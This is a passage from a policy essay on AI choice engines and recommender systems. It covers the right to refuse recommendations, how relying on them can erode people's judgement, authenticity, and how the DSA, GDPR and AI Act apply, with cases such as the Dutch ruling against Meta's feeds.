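Even an open recommendation may leave little real choice if hardly anyone turns it down. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay criticising *Liberal AI*, imagines a choice engine that is right so often that "overriding it starts to feel like pride". Its users could refuse at any time but gradually stop wanting to.

A low refusal rate doesn't by itself show that something is wrong. The relevant measure is how many of the people with good reason to refuse do so. Suppose 100 people receive a recommendation and five refuse it. If it suits everyone except those five, the right to refuse is working perfectly. If it suits only 60 people, at least 35 have accepted something that doesn't suit them.

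Researchers can measure how readily people refuse a recommendation by recommending a worse option at random. In the savings-plan experiment described earlier, participants could always pick the other fund, but the chatbot still led many of them to the worse one. That chatbot was trying to persuade them, so people might more readily refuse recommendations from a neutral choice engine.

How often people refuse a recommendation also depends on how hard refusing is. Suppose three people would gain 2, 5 and 20 points by refusing. If refusing takes 1 point of effort, it is worthwhile for all three, but if it takes 6 points, it is worthwhile only for the third. The added effort deters the other two even if they are right that another option is better. This is a problem for Sunstein's moderately paternalistic engines, because an extra click can deter sensible refusals as well as biased ones.

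Users seem to ignore many of the controls that platforms give them. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, cites a review by Stray and colleagues which found that many users see no value in these controls. But Brown notes that this evidence concerns existing controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind. He also describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let people set limits on their phone use which they could not easily override. Without any reward, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them to the end of the study. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. People may use a control more when a single decision has a large and lasting effect.

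A right to refuse can also protect people who never use it, because a company that knows its customers can easily leave has a reason to treat all of them well. This works only if enough customers notice when the recommendations get worse.

### Practice in choosing and the value of deciding

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill gives two reasons for letting people choose. The first is that they usually know their own circumstances better than anyone else does. AI weakens this reason if it can predict what people will want or regret better than they can. The second, which would hold even if an adviser were infallible, is that choosing develops judgement. Mill wrote that people's mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used".

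Cosmos Institute accuses Sunstein of relying on the first reason and neglecting the second. A buyer who accepts a recommended car may get a better one than she would have chosen, but she has not weighed price against comfort or worked out what she cares about. One such purchase hardly matters, but if she makes every important decision this way for many years, she may lose the judgement she needs to use her right to refuse well.

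The essay describes a cycle that could make this worse. Suppose a person chooses well 70 per cent of the time and a choice engine 80 per cent, so deferring to it gains 10 percentage points. If lack of practice then lowers the person's success rate to 60 per cent, deferring gains 20 points, which strengthens the case for it. Each decision to defer may be reasonable, although the person would have preferred to keep the skill.

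The essay's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of task. It cites the experiment by Bastani and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which students who practised with ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on the practice work and 17 per cent lower on a later exam without it. A person choosing insurance usually just wants good insurance and isn't trying to learn a skill, as maths students are when they practise.

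Some choices also teach people very little. Someone who buys a car every ten years gets perhaps five attempts in a lifetime and never finds out how the other cars would have turned out, while reliable intuition takes long practice and clear feedback. Comparing insurance policies by hand takes time that people could spend on decisions they care about more, such as how to raise a child or run a business. The objection is therefore weak against a tool that helps with pensions and much stronger against a single assistant that people consult about everything, including what to say to their friends.

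The essay also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that people learn some things only by taking part in an activity. This applies even to rare purchases. A buyer may discover during a test drive that a high seat matters to her, which she couldn't have told a choice engine beforehand. Engines could allow for this by showing people a few contrasting options before asking what they want. Sunstein also proposes letting users choose between a version with little detail and one that tells them everything, so that people who want to weigh the options themselves can.

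People may also value deciding for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this in an experiment where participants could keep control of a risky project or hand it to someone else. Participants stated the minimum effort they would require from the other person before handing over control. At that level of effort, keeping control and handing it over should be equally attractive, and each option amounts to a gamble with known payoffs and probabilities.

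The same participants later put a cash value on both gambles, without being in control of anything. Most valued the gamble from giving up control more highly, so they had sacrificed money to keep the decision. Someone who valued the gamble from keeping control at $10 and the one from giving it up at $12, for example, had in effect paid $2 to decide for themselves.

This counts more against agents and strict shortlists than against choice engines, whose users still make the final decision. It also doesn't show that people want to decide everything, since Sunstein notes that some pay to have others choose for them. But it is a problem for anyone who measures welfare in money. A choice engine that treated a preference for deciding as a bias would try to correct something people may reasonably care about.

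### Filtering and the person one becomes

Brown asks how recommender systems affect authenticity, including people's ability to act on desires they endorse. Someone may want to watch another video and also wish they didn't want to. Brown argues that recommenders make this conflict worse because they learn mainly from behaviour. A user who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or looked away to talk to their spouse. The system records twelve seconds in every case and may show them more of the same.

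Choice engines avoid some of this by asking people what they want, but the questions can lead to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simple measure replaces a person's richer values. For example, someone who wants to be healthy buys a step counter and ends up caring about the number of steps. A shopper who fills in a form about price, weight and battery life may come to judge laptops only by those three things. The scores in the Medicare trial seem to have changed people's priorities in a similar way.

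A choice engine also needs a way to tell a bias from a genuine preference. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, Sunstein and Thaler treat inconsistent choices as evidence of error. But when someone eats sensibly all day and orders a dessert at ten in the evening, it may be a lapse, or the treat that makes the rest of the diet bearable. Cosmos Institute objects that the engine would end up deciding such questions, and that its users would mistake its idea of a rational person for their own. An engine could instead ask in advance whether the person wants help resisting dessert, and accept the answer.

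Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. Advice from friends and relatives influences people in a similar way and often helps them learn who they are. Brown thinks authenticity doesn't require people to work everything out alone.

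The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who rely on algorithms to learn about themselves give up the job of making up their own minds. Brown replies that the recommendations led House to ask a question, which she answered herself rather than simply accepting a verdict.

But people can also draw the wrong conclusion. In one of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim woman, sees a lot of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She assumes she must be behaving like a conservative, so she spends less time with her conservative relatives. The system may instead have chosen the posts because of the neighbourhood she lives in. The explanation "People like you enjoyed this" would not have helped her, because she needed to know that "like you" meant people who live nearby.

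Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their suggestions. These aims can conflict, because someone who controls everything they see may never see an unexpected suggestion that makes them think. One solution is for the system to show users what it has detected and let them choose whether to see more.

This also helps with the jazz fan who became a country fan after a year of recommendations. The recommendations may also have produced the listener's approval of the change, so how the change happened is better evidence than that approval of whether the new taste is the listener's own. If the app kept offering jazz, explained why it was suggesting country and made it easy to go back, there is good reason to think it is. That reason is much weaker if the app quietly dropped jazz because country fans listen for longer.

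### How aids can add to autonomy

There is no neutral way to present more options than a person can look at. This is easy to miss in the objections, which can sound as if people would choose freely without the software. Yeung reports that the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300, so something has to determine which 300. Showing the newest first would favour people who post often, and a random selection would often leave out the posts the user cares about most.

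An aid can improve a person's options by revealing ones they would have missed, as the Swedish job recommendations seem to have done. The job seekers were already free to apply, but that freedom does little for a person's autonomy if they don't know an opening exists.

An aid can also help people pursue goals they already have. Calboli and Engelen argue that AI could make nudges more respectful of people's own goals by identifying what each person wants and which kinds of nudge work on them. For instance, a savings reminder could go only to people who want to save more. They add that governments can't simply copy the methods that have worked for companies.

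Delegating can also be an exercise of autonomy. The people who set limits on their phones did so because they didn't trust their later impulses. Someone could similarly tell an agent to renew the cheapest insurance policy that covers their medicines, and to ask first if the price rises by more than $50. They have set the standard, still decide the unusual cases and can cancel the arrangement. This is very different from telling an agent to buy whatever seems best. The arrangement also fits Wall's view of an autonomous life, because the person still governs the part they have delegated.

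### What European law requires

European law addresses some of the issues these objections raise. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, and imposes extra duties on very large ones, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk.

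| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Platforms must not use designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely | Since February 2024 |
| DSA, Article 27 | Platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations. If they offer several versions, users must be able to switch easily, in the place where they see the content | Since February 2024 |
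| DSA, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version that doesn't use profiling | Since 2023 for the first platforms |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans AI that distorts people's behaviour through manipulation, or by exploiting certain vulnerabilities, in ways likely to cause significant harm | Since February 2025 |
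| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing high-risk AI must be able to understand, disregard and override it | Originally due in August 2026 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the rules would apply from December 2027 at the latest. The date from which Article 14 applies may therefore have changed.

Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act come closest to a right to refuse steering. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that Article 38 covers recommended advertisements too, so users of very large platforms should be able to turn off advertising based on profiling. But platforms may keep profiling as the default, so a user who prefers a feed without it has to find the setting and change it.

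Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions, so it does not protect a shopper who follows a recommendation, because the shopper decides. It is less clear whether the article applies when an official or a bank employee nearly always follows a score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The article can therefore apply even when a person formally makes the final decision.

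The AI Act's ban on manipulation resembles Susser and colleagues' definition of it, but also requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, so a banner that led loss-averse shoppers to spend slightly more would probably be legal under Article 5. Article 14 lets the people who supervise a system override it, but does not extend that power to the people it affects. It could still affect strict shortlists, since a medical system that never let doctors choose an option outside its list would be hard to reconcile with a duty to let them disregard its output.

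### How platforms have applied the right to refuse

A Dutch case shows how a platform can offer a choice but make it hard to keep. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Fabbri explains in *Ineffective by design* (2026) that users could select a feed without profiling, but the apps returned to the profiled one whenever users reopened them or moved to another section. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would have had to repeat the choice 3,650 times a year. The version without profiling also lacked some of the usual functions.

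On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38. It said that making users choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy, which also breached Article 25. The court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to find. Meta argued that the order should end after the Dutch elections that month and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months.

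Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although about 4 per cent of users could not see them until at least mid-March. An appeal court upheld the ruling in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but will not re-examine the facts. Users elsewhere in the EU don't benefit from the order. The German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) had already complained about Meta under the same two articles.

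According to *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, YouTube users can get recommendations without profiling only by turning off their watch history, which means losing their record of what they have watched. In February 2026, EDRi found no mention of this option on the account setup screens, though there was a warning that turning off the history would affect recommendations in other Google products. EDRi argues that this design breaks three articles of the DSA, and it submitted the complaint to the Belgian regulator in March 2026.

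It can also be hard to check whether a setting does anything. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the audits that very large platforms must undergo. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, wrote that it could not determine whether choosing a different option had properly changed the recommendations throughout the period it examined. A user would find this even harder, because a feed changes all the time anyway.

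The European Commission has acted on related problems. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA, partly because the blue checkmarks that X sold misled users about which accounts it had verified. In July 2026 it reached the preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations. But Fabbri notes that, as of that month, the Commission had not given an official interpretation of how platforms should let users switch feeds.

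Many Europeans say they would like to switch to a feed without profiling. Campaigners commissioned a YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in spring 2024, and 61 per cent wanted recommender systems based on behavioural profiling turned off (People vs Big Tech, *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off*, 2024). Support for turning profiling off by default was highest in Ireland, at 77 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed*. People may answer differently once they have tried a feed without profiling and found it dull.

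There are no reliable public figures on how many users switch off personalised ranking. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research to help it find out how often users change these settings. Even good figures would need careful reading, because a user who stays with the profiled feed may like it, may not know about the alternative, or may have given up after the app kept switching back. Researchers with access to Meta's data could use the Dutch order to separate these explanations, by comparing how many people used the feed without profiling before and after January 2026, in the Netherlands and in countries where the old design remained.
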